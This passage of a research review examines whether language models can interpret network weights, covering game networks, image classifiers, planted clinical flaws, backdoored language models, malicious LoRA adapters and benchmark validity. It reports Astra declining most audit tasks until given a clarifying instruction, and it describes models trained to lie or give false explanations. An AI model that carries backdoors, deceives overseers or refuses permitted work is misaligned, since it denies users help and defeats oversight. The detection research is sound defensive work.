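In Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes, and the agent has to walk to one and hit it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra identified the nine holes and the game in all three runs. But it wrongly described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them and avoiding the action that hits them. An earlier network had trained for only ten million steps and used only six of the holes. Astra identified those six but called the game a treasure hunt.

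In the falling asteroid game, the agent is an asteroid that has to hit a spaceship on the bottom row while dodging its bullets. Astra described an agent that descends past moving hazards towards a moving target, which is almost exactly right, but called the game Frogger all three times. It reported that the "up" action has no effect but did not mention that the ship fires the hazards.

In the two-way shooter, the agent stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire at targets above and below. Astra worked this out in one run, reasoning that "up" and "down" had strong, specialised weights although the agent never left its row, so they had to do something other than move it. The answers from the other two runs wrongly described the targets as things to catch and compared the game to Asterix, another Atari game.

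Some of what Astra missed may not be in the weights. A network that only has to dodge bullets doesn't need information about where they come from. But the mole-hitting action must be in the weights, because the network has to choose it at the right moment. To find it, Astra would have had to follow the weights from the inputs to the actions. Astra did use the action weights in its one good answer about the shooter, so it did not always read only the first layer.

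### Image classifiers with familiar and unfamiliar subjects

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Nazmus Sakib Ahmed tested Claude Opus 5.5 on convolutional image classifiers, where the grid no longer helps. Their first-layer filters slide across the whole image, so the weights do not correspond to fixed positions in the image. The prompt identified the input channels only as red, green and blue and did not say what the outputs meant.

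Ahmed trained networks with about 125,000 weights on five datasets and gave Opus every weight, rounded to three decimal places. The rounding removed very little information, since networks rebuilt from the prompt text were within 0.33 percentage points of their original accuracy. Opus had no code, calculator or other tools, and answered each question in a fresh session.

Opus was good at local arithmetic. In the sessions Ahmed counted, 162 of the 164 items it quoted from the weights were correct. It also drew sound conclusions from them. For example, these networks keep a running average of how much their activations vary. The average starts at 1, and each training step multiplies the old value by 0.9 before adding a tenth of the new measurement. After three steps, the starting value contributes 0.9³ = 0.729. Opus found averages close to this and correctly inferred that the network had trained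 for about three steps.

Opus also correctly inferred that one dataset was greyscale, although the prompt described the input as colour. If the three colour channels are identical, training changes their weights by identical amounts, so any difference between those weights comes from their random starting values. These lie between −1/√27 and 1/√27, or about ±0.192, so the difference can't exceed 0.385. The largest difference in the two networks was 0.367. This evidence was weaker than Opus assumed, because the largest differences in two networks trained on colour photographs of food were also just below the limit.

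Opus did much worse at saying what the images showed:

| Network trained on | What Opus answered | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 90%, 92% |
| KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 80%, 85% |
| Cats and dogs | CIFAKE (real and AI-made images); cats and dogs | 30%; 35% |
| Fast food | CIFAR-10 | 45%, 50%, 60% |

The wrong answers were mostly better-known datasets of similar form. CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, and the fast-food networks had inputs and outputs of the same size. Shape cannot be the only reason, though, because the KMNIST networks had the same shape and Opus answered differently for them.

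### Reordered labels

To find out where the correct CIFAR-10 answers came from, Ahmed changed the order of one network's outputs. In CIFAR-10's standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the network's accuracy unchanged.

Opus still found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together, so it was reading the output layer correctly. But it concluded that the groups matched the standard order and named the classes from memory. All nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. For example, it identified the outputs for automobiles and trucks as deer and horses.

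The nine errors are not independent evidence. In the standard order, outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 are bird, deer, dog and horse, so a model that assumes this order must get every vehicle wrong. The test does show that Opus assumed the standard order when the weights contradicted it. Opus had described the problem itself in a session on the original network: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

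Ahmed also shuffled the weights of the CIFAR-10 network. Opus detected that the split between vehicles and animals had disappeared, and its confidence fell to 45%, but its top answer was still CIFAR-10. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would have marked this one correct, even though the shuffled weights were meaningless.

The fifth dataset, SAT-6, consists of satellite images in six classes such as trees, water and roads. One network classified them with 99.57% accuracy. Opus, with 70% confidence, mistook this network for a classifier of CIFAR-10 animal photographs and got all six classes wrong. Opus did correctly trace a feature that responds to dark green to output 4, but it labelled that output "frog" instead of "trees".

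A second SAT-6 network had stopped training after three steps and was only 36% accurate. Opus named four of its six classes but did not match them to the right outputs. Its answer was a generic list of landscape types, given with 3% confidence, so the higher score came from a lucky guess.

Ahmed concludes that Opus combines local arithmetic with expectations about well-known datasets, and finds no sign that it follows the computation from input to output. The errors fit this account, but the evidence is limited. Most tests, including the one with reordered labels, consist of a single session with one model. The wording of that test also invited Opus to name a well-known dataset. Ahmed never asked Opus to calculate a network's output for a particular image, and relied partly on Opus's own reports of which layers it had read closely.

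The lack of tools may matter even more. Working through 125,000 weights by hand in one reply might be impossible for any reader, and the session on the accurate SAT-6 network hit its output limit. If Opus could have run code, it might have traced the green feature back to real image patterns, or it might still have mistaken the trees for a frog.

### Reading with analysis code

In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested language models that could analyse weights with code but could not run the target network. The ten tasks include identifying what a small network was trained to do, finding induction heads in a transformer, and working out what fine-tuning taught a model from the change in its weights. To prevent memorised answers, the researchers retrain the target networks with new random seeds and reorder their hidden units.

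On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 on these tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. DeepSeek v4-flash scored lowest of the five models, at 0.470. These are lower bounds, because any run that the automatic audit flagged for a possible rule violation counts as 0 until a person reviews it. Each model had only one or two attempts per task. The tasks also differ from those in the tests without tools, so comparing the scores doesn't measure how much the code helped.

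Goworek and colleagues obtained a more complete reading of a network whose weights had been written directly, without training. Takehi and colleagues had found that Astra can also write game-playing networks this way. Goworek and colleagues gave one of these networks, which plays Breakout, to Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The models could use code to analyse the weights but were told not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

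That is far better than the trained decompilers for compiled transformers, which matched the original program's outputs at most 73% of the time. But this network was, in effect, a compiled program. Its units acted as on-off switches, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, whereas a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning uses nearly all its weights. Goworek and colleagues decompiled only networks that language models had written, so they did not test learned weights, on which Baker's decompilers did much worse than on compiled ones.

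### Finding planted flaws

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tried a practical use for weight reading. They trained small networks to apply a clinical protocol for radiotherapy and planted flaws through the training data. Some networks did not learn one of the protocol's rules because another feature made it unnecessary during training. Others applied a dose limit for the spinal cord that was wrong by 3 gray (a unit of radiation dose), or had a hidden trigger. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the protocol and the weights, but no tools or patient data.

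The language model named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 flawed networks. It did so for all 15 with a missing rule or a shifted limit, but for only one of the three with a trigger. Nusrat and Nusrat checked every claim by running the networks on about 420,000 requests.

The success on the 15 networks is real but relatively easy to explain. Each flaw was visible in single units, and simple statistics, chosen separately for each type of flaw, also detected them. The protocol also gave Opus a list of what the network should do, so it could look for whatever was missing. Someone searching for an unknown backdoor has no such list. Nusrat and Nusrat conclude that the method can locate certain flaws in small networks but cannot certify that a network is correct.

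Goworek and colleagues looked for hidden behaviour in language models with 190 million weights. They trained one model on clean text and another on text with a planted backdoor, which makes the model write gibberish after a particular keyword. Astra was told that one of the two was poisoned, and it could open the weight files but not use code. It identified the poisoned model in all ten runs.

Astra's evidence came mostly from the backdoor's gibberish response and had little to do with the trigger. The gibberish was drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, including reserve tokens that hardly ever occur in normal text. Training had changed the weights for these reserve tokens in the poisoned model, while in the clean model they still looked like random starting values. The same kind of trace revealed the layout of the games, but a backdoor that responds with an ordinary sentence would probably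 not leave it. When the researchers instead added the backdoor by further training the finished clean model, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

They also tested LoRA adapters for another small language model. Astra had to pick which of two adapters gave the model a malicious personality, such as always lying, and was right in 23 of 32 cases. This is weak evidence that Astra does better than chance, because the 32 cases repeat a few comparisons among only four adapters, two harmless and two malicious. When the malicious adapter had a backdoor instead, Astra was right in 30 of 64 cases, no better than guessing. It never identified a trigger or described what a poisoned model or malicious adapter did.

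All these tests with language models were also easier than a real audit, because Astra knew that exactly one of two candidates was bad. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes earlier experiments by the same researchers that show how much this helps. With code for analysing the weights, a leading language model picked the backdoored network from a pair of tiny classifiers in all 20 trials. When it judged one model at a time, it raised no false alarms on 21 clean models but caught only 2 of the 17 with backdoors. It could often tell which output had been altered, but it reported a backdoor only when it had also identified the trigger.

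## How much a benchmark score says about usefulness

A language model can always pick the backdoored network out of a pair and still miss most backdoors when it judges one network at a time, so relying on the first score alone would badly overestimate its ability. The usefulness of trained meta-models is similarly hard to judge, because researchers mostly score them on networks that nobody needs to understand. Atkinson notes that much of the work predicts training settings and accuracy for small image models or even smaller networks. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues say that most benchmark networks are far smaller and simpler than the models people deploy.

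To get from a good score to the conclusion that a method will help people understand real networks, one has to accept four claims:

1. The meta-model correctly answers some question about networks built for the test.
2. It does so by finding the relevant property in the weights, rather than a regularity that happens to accompany it.
3. It would also find the property in networks that nobody built for the test.
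4. Its answers there would be worth having, because researchers don't already know them and couldn't get them more cheaply by running the network.

The score itself supports only the first claim.

### What a pass is worth

How much a good score should raise anyone's confidence depends on how often useless methods get one too. Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 proposed methods would help with real networks and 900 would not, so the prior chance that a method is useful is 10%. Bayes' theorem gives the chance after it passes a test:

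P(useful | pass) = P(pass | useful) × P(useful) / P(pass)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 methods are useful, and that 90% of the useful methods and 60% of the useless ones pass an easy test. Then 90 useful and 540 useless methods pass, so the chance that a passing method is useful is 90/630, or about 14%. If the same 90 useful methods pass a stricter test but only 10% of the useless ones do, the chance is 90/180, or 50%.

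| Test | Useful methods that pass | Useless methods that pass | Chance of being useful after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 14% | 2.7% |
| Strict | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% | 1.2% |

Useful methods score equally well on both tests, so the tests differ only in how well useless methods score. A score of 99% is therefore weak evidence that a method is useful if a crude method would score nearly as high.

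Passing several easy tests is weaker evidence of usefulness if useless methods can pass them all for the same reason. If useless methods passed each of five such tests independently, a method that passed all five would have about a 46% chance of being useful. But if they pass by relying on the size of the weights, which tracks how well training went in all five tests, a useless method that passes one will pass the rest. Passing the other four then leaves the chance at 14%.

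Nobody knows how often useless methods pass, but researchers can roughly estimate this by running methods that plainly don't interpret anything. One example is the set of 56 weight statistics that predicted accuracy almost perfectly. Another is the classifier Kabra and colleagues used to show that their language model's 45% plateau required no information from the weight matrices.

### Easy tasks as a stand-in for interpretability

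Dordevic's (2023) Cambridge master's thesis, *Pre-training Meta-models for Interpretability*, used easier tasks to gauge what meta-models might be capable of, because labelled data for interpretability itself was too expensive. Dordevic reasoned that a meta-model that failed these tasks would be unlikely to manage interpretability, while success would only hint that it might.

With the invented numbers, passing the easy test multiplies the odds that a method is useful by only 1.5, while failing it divides them by 4.

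Dordevic also ranked the easy tasks. Predicting the learning rate or the optimiser concerns how the network was trained, whereas predicting something about the training data may require finding the features the network detects. To test prediction of the training data, Dordevic trained about 7,500 small image classifiers, each on nine of the ten handwritten digits. The meta-model had to predict the missing digit from the weights.

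The meta-model identified the missing digit in 93.75% of the test networks, compared with 10% for guessing. But the classifiers' outputs were always in numerical order, so the fourth output stood for 4 in a network never trained on a 3, and for 3 in a network never trained on a 7. The meta-model might only have had to find where the sequence skipped a digit. When Dordevic shuffled the order of the outputs, accuracy fell to 37.8%. Dordevic concluded that the meta-model had probably relied on predictable patterns in the last layer.

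The two versions of the task also disagreed about whether a new training method was an improvement. Dordevic first trained the meta-model to fill in missing weights, much as some language models learn by filling in missing words, and then trained it on the digit task:

| Version of the task | Training networks | Without the extra stage | With the extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs in numerical order | 5,000 | 93.8% | 84.5% |
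| Outputs in numerical order | 500 | 63.5% | 45.8% |
| Outputs shuffled | 5,000 | 37.8% | 40.0% |
| Outputs shuffled | 500 | 20.8% | 30.2% |

A researcher who tested only on the first version would have abandoned the extra stage, but would have kept it after testing only on the second. Dordevic suspects that the extra stage made the meta-model generalise better and so rely less on patterns in the last layer. If so, the meta-model that scored higher on the first version was worse at reading weights. The gain with 500 networks is too large to be chance, though the gain with 5,000 could be.

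Another of Dordevic's results shows why meta-models should be compared with simpler methods. On networks that all shared one random seed, the meta-model identified how the starting weights had been set with 95.4% accuracy, but a linear formula applied to the raw weights reached 94.6%.

Failing an easy task is evidence against a method only if a useful method would have passed. Atkinson's meta-model for text-processing networks did badly until it was trained on much more data, so an early failure would have reflected the amount of data more than the method.

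### Questions with known answers

Researchers can label thousands of networks only for questions they can already answer. A meta-model that learns to reproduce those answers may be faster than existing methods, but it has not yet produced any new information.

To get around this, the blog post *weight oracles notes* proposes fitting simple classifiers to a target model's activations and training a meta-model to predict the classifiers' outputs from the target's weights, in the hope that the meta-model will develop a more general understanding. The author considers this the weakest part of the idea and does not yet know how to train such a model without labels that would require interpretability to be solved already.

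Labelled properties may also be unusually easy to detect. Deliberately training a behaviour into a model can leave much cruder traces than ordinary training does. For example, the backdoor that Astra detected in small language models had altered the weights of reserve tokens, which almost never appear in normal text. Planted behaviours may therefore be a biased sample of the behaviours that auditors want to find.

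A good reply to this is that nobody could score the methods at all without planted answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, finds no widely accepted standards for evaluation. Researchers judge one family of methods by how well it reconstructs activations and another by how completely it covers a circuit, so the results are hard to compare. The review lists synthetic tasks with known circuits among the possible remedies, though it raises the question of whether there is an objectively right explanation of a network's mechanism.

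Without known answers, evaluators would have to judge explanations by how convincing they sound. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Opus gave a detailed account of the image classifier with reordered labels. Every class pair it interpreted was wrong, which evaluators could tell only because they knew the labels.

Some tasks are also worth solving for their own sake. A backdoor detector is useful to a site that hosts LoRA adapters even if its method is shallow, provided it works on the adapters people upload. Ranking networks by accuracy is similarly useful to someone who has the networks but no test data. For such purposes, the four claims above reduce to whether the test networks resemble the real ones and whether the false alarms are tolerable. The objection to easy tasks applies when researchers present the score as evidence of progress towards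 something else.

### Answers that running the network would give

Even a meta-model that avoids shortcuts may be solving a task that doesn't require the weights. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) studies probing, which describes a network by its outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Training optimises these inputs and fits a predictor that turns the outputs into an answer. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't affect its outputs, so probing avoids the permutation problem.

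Researchers had mostly used probing as an addition to weight-reading methods. Kahana and colleagues found that plain probing worked "surprisingly well" by itself, and then improved it by having a small shared network generate all the inputs. In a later comparison of accuracy predictors, *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) lists a Kendall's τ of about 0.89 and 0.93 for plain probing on two benchmarks. Doubling the inputs from 64 to 128 made almost no difference. Unterthiner and colleagues' weight statistics scored in the same range, though not necessarily on the same networks.

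Similarly, a prompting tool that needs no access to the weights came within a percentage point of the introspection adapter's score on AuditBench.

### A test of what the weights add

Liu and Yang designed an experiment to separate three things that demonstrations of weight reading often mix: having the weights, being able to calculate, and being willing to attempt the task. They trained small networks to predict whether a patient with bleeding around the brain would die within a month. The patients were simulated, 20,000 for each network, so the true relationships were known.

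Most of the networks had 20 inputs. Ten were clinical facts such as age and sex, and ten were invented laboratory values, l₁ to l₁₀, each between 0 and 10. The laboratory values had no medical meaning, so a language model could not guess their effects. Liu and Yang planted one of two relationships among them by changing the log-odds of death (the natural logarithm of the odds), or planted nothing:

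threshold: + 0.9 × max(l₃ − 6, 0)

interaction: + 1.6 × σ(l₅) × σ(l₈), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

The threshold has no effect until l₃ exceeds 6. When l₃ is 9, it adds 2.7 to the log-odds of death, which multiplies the odds by about 15. The interaction adds about 1.6 when l₅ and l₈ are both 8, but almost nothing when either is 2.

GPT-6 Astra had to explain each network and write a simple formula that imitated it. A planted relationship counted as recovered if its effect in the formula had the right direction and at least half its strength in the network. Astra either read the weights in the prompt, without tools, or used a calculator that ran Python code. One version of the calculator held the weights, and the other only returned the network's predictions for inputs Astra chose.

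| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

A dash marks a condition that Liu and Yang did not run. With a calculator, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs. It also raised no false alarms in the 21 runs on networks with nothing planted.

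Without tools, Astra read the 353-weight networks reliably. At 3,457 weights it succeeded four times out of six, but that overstates its accuracy, because its estimates of the interaction ranged from zero to 2.4 times the true strength. Astra wrote that it could not carry out its planned calculations, so it calculated the network's behaviour near one average patient and extrapolated linearly. The result was correct near that patient but described the network's behaviour elsewhere badly.

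Astra was reading what the small networks compute, not just recognising a pattern in their weights. Liu and Yang took two networks with 105 weights, reordered the hidden units, and flipped the signs of the incoming and outgoing weights for half of them. Reordering doesn't change a network's output, and neither does flipping the signs, because these networks use tanh and tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Astra's estimates of the planted effects hardly changed, going from 2.35 to 2.44 in one network and from 1.72 to 1.71 in the other.

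But the weights gave no measurable benefit once Astra could calculate. With only the predictions, the estimated strength was 0.97 to 1.10 times the true strength, as accurate as with the weights.

The same was true in a more practical test. Liu and Yang trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of the patients. Astra had to find any group whose predicted risk was out of line with its other characteristics. In the six runs where Astra had a calculator, three with the weights and three without, it found the right group every time and set the group's boundaries almost exactly. In six runs on an unbiased network, it raised one false alarm, in a run with the weights.

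A simple program that searched through combinations of patient characteristics also found the group, in under a second, although it set the age limit at 70. Liu and Yang designed the program's search knowing what kind of group they had planted. Astra had to design its own search, and Liu and Yang see designing the search as the main thing a language model contributes.

Astra performed worst at editing the weights, the only task that requires them. When asked to raise this patient group's log-odds by 1.6 without changing other patients', Astra with the calculator raised them by 1.48 to 1.49 but shifted other patients' log-odds by 0.20 to 0.21 on average. A short script did slightly better on both measures, raising the group's log-odds by 1.51 and shifting other patients' by an average of 0.13.

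The experiment also shows that a failing score can reflect refusals rather than inability. Under a one-sentence system instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often on the ground that the question had no unique answer. Liu and Yang then added a paragraph telling it to choose the most defensible interpretation and continue, and it declined none of 24 tasks.

An accurate reading can also be of limited use if it describes accidents of training. With the calculator, Astra listed three to eight unexpected relationships in each network that had nothing planted. These were real features of the networks, correctly measured, but they were small accidents that did not exist in the simulated population. Some recurred in three networks trained on different samples from the same patients, so agreement between networks does not rule out such accidents.

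Reading the weights can still help in some cases. A network with 20 inputs and a smooth output is easy to explore from outside, and a random sample of 1,000 patients would include about 40 from the affected group. But a backdoor that responds to one particular phrase could stay hidden through millions of queries. Nusrat and Nusrat also found that Opus did worse with a limited number of queries and no tools than with the weights. Liu and Yang suggest that whether weights help depends on the budget for queries and calculation. Still, their result means that high scores on networks like theirs cannot show that reading weights is worthwhile, since a method without the weights passes just as easily.

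### Checking where a description comes from

A meta-model that answers in sentences can also succeed without reading the target, because it may have learned the answer in its own training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) for language models that describe another model's activations. They define privileged information as information available from a model's internals but not from prompting the model or reading its input.

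One study first tested methods on questions from earlier work, such as naming a country's currency from the activations that the country's name produces. Its baseline gave the describing model the input text instead of activations. For Llama, the baseline averaged 64% accuracy, as did LIT, which trains the describing model on activations. Patchscopes, which inserts activations into a prompt without any training, averaged 38%. For Ministral, the baseline beat both methods. Success on these questions is therefore no evidence that a method reports anything about the target model beyond its input.

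Li and colleagues then created questions that only the target could answer. They trained it on biographies of invented people, which included their favourite foods, sports and so on. In the first version, the facts fitted stereotypes suggested by the people's names. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people, and in the third, they made up both the names and the facts. LIT scored 72%, 3% and 0% on the people's countries of origin in the three versions, respectively. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact in the third version, although the target had learned them.

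In a further control, Li and colleagues trained the describing model on the invented facts and used a target that had never been trained on them. A faithful description of the target would have contained none of these facts, but LIT still gave answers that matched them for 12% to 45% of the questions, depending on the kind of fact.

These results concern activations, two methods and models with about 8 billion weights, so they don't show that weight readers have the same fault. But the same test would be easy to apply to weight readers. Researchers could train a target model on invented facts, leave those facts out of the meta-model's training, and compare the meta-model's answers about the target with its answers about a copy that wasn't trained on those facts. Swadha and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they swapped one adapter for another, and found that an encoder had been producing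 plausible instructions without using the weights.

### Rebuilding a network from a description

If a description captures what a network does, someone should be able to build an equivalent network from it. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. A language model wrote small transformers directly in code, without training them, for 13 algorithmic tasks such as sorting and multiplication. Opus 5.5 then described the best network for each task in at most 200 words, and a fresh session of Opus built a new network from only the task and the description. It did this twice per task, and every rebuilt network got all the new test examples right.

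That perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because Opus could write perfect networks for these tasks without seeing any description. The researchers therefore included a control in which Opus knew the task but had no description. The new networks had on average 1.7 times as many weights as the originals when Opus had the description, and about 2,000 times as many when it didn't. The descriptions evidently conveyed how the originals worked, not just what they were for.

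The researchers also tested four language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. These tasks have no exact algorithm, so the original networks were imperfect and a description had more to capture. The rebuilt networks lost about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. Their predictions correlated with the originals' at 0.74, compared with 0.51 in the control.

However, Mehta and colleagues had instructed the language model to make the original networks understandable, and the algorithmic ones were tiny. The network for greatest common divisors, for instance, repeatedly replaces two numbers with their difference and the smaller of the two. Starting from 48 and 18, this gives 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, 6 and 12, 6 and 6, and finally 0 and 6, so the answer is 6. One sentence is enough to describe such a network, but there may be no comparable sentence for a network that learned from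 data, and the experiment doesn't test whether a meta-model could find one.

The test would still be demanding for learned networks, but it would need care. The description "this network sorts numbers" could pass, because anyone could use it to build a network with the same outputs, even if the mechanism were completely different. A description that omitted a backdoor would also pass unless the test inputs included the trigger.

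### Help with tasks chosen afterwards

The blog post *Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes scoring an interpretability method by how useful its analysis is for later tasks. The method analyses a model once, with no information about how the analysis will be used. A separate agent then attempts a set of new tasks about the model's behaviour, with and without the analysis. The score depends on how much better the agent does with the analysis and how much computation the analysis saves.

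The tasks have to take a lot of computation to solve by running the model but little to check. Suggested tasks include predicting which of several training examples would improve the model most and estimating how well it could do with the best possible prompt. One estimate is that about 25 tasks might be enough. Because the method isn't given the tasks in advance, it can't succeed with a shortcut that suits only one question. Comparing the agent's performance with and without the analysis accounts for whatever the agent could have found out anyway.

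The proposal excludes tasks that need another language model as judge, since methods would learn to exploit the judge's biases. This rules out some of the questions that matter most for safety, including whether a model is scheming. The author also sees a 15% chance that improved methods of searching over inputs and outputs will beat interpretability on every task of the kind proposed.

Nobody seems to have scored a weight-reading meta-model this way, but Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower version for other interpretability tools in *Pando*. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Each rule depended on one to four of ten listed facts. An agent received ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

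Some of the models had also learned to explain their rule honestly, some gave no explanation, and some had learned to give a false one. This matters because a tool may appear to reveal a model's workings when the model would have explained itself if asked. The table shows the percentage of decisions that the agent predicted correctly:

| Received in addition to ten decisions | Honest models | Models without explanations | Misleading models |
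|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact affects the decision, helped in all three cases, but with honest models it was no better than asking them. Circuit tracing, which maps the internal steps behind an output, didn't reliably help, nor did several other well-known tools.

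Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the observed decisions, V the model's explanation, R the tool's report, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. For the best possible predictor,

gain in accuracy from R ≤ √(½ × I(Y; R | D, V, X))

where I is the information that R provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If that is 0.02 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), the tool can raise accuracy by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. If it is zero, the tool is worthless for this purpose, however accurate its report may be.

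The researchers admit that simple rules over labelled facts are unrealistic, but argue that tools which perform poorly in such favourable conditions are unlikely to work in a real audit. Their results also suggest that access to a model's internals helps most when there are few decisions to observe. When the agent received only three decisions, relevance patching raised its accuracy by about ten points for models that gave no explanation or a false one, and the advantage shrank as the number of decisions grew. Ordinary observation rarely reveals backdoors, so they are a better test of what weight reading can add than most of the tasks on which researchers have scored it.
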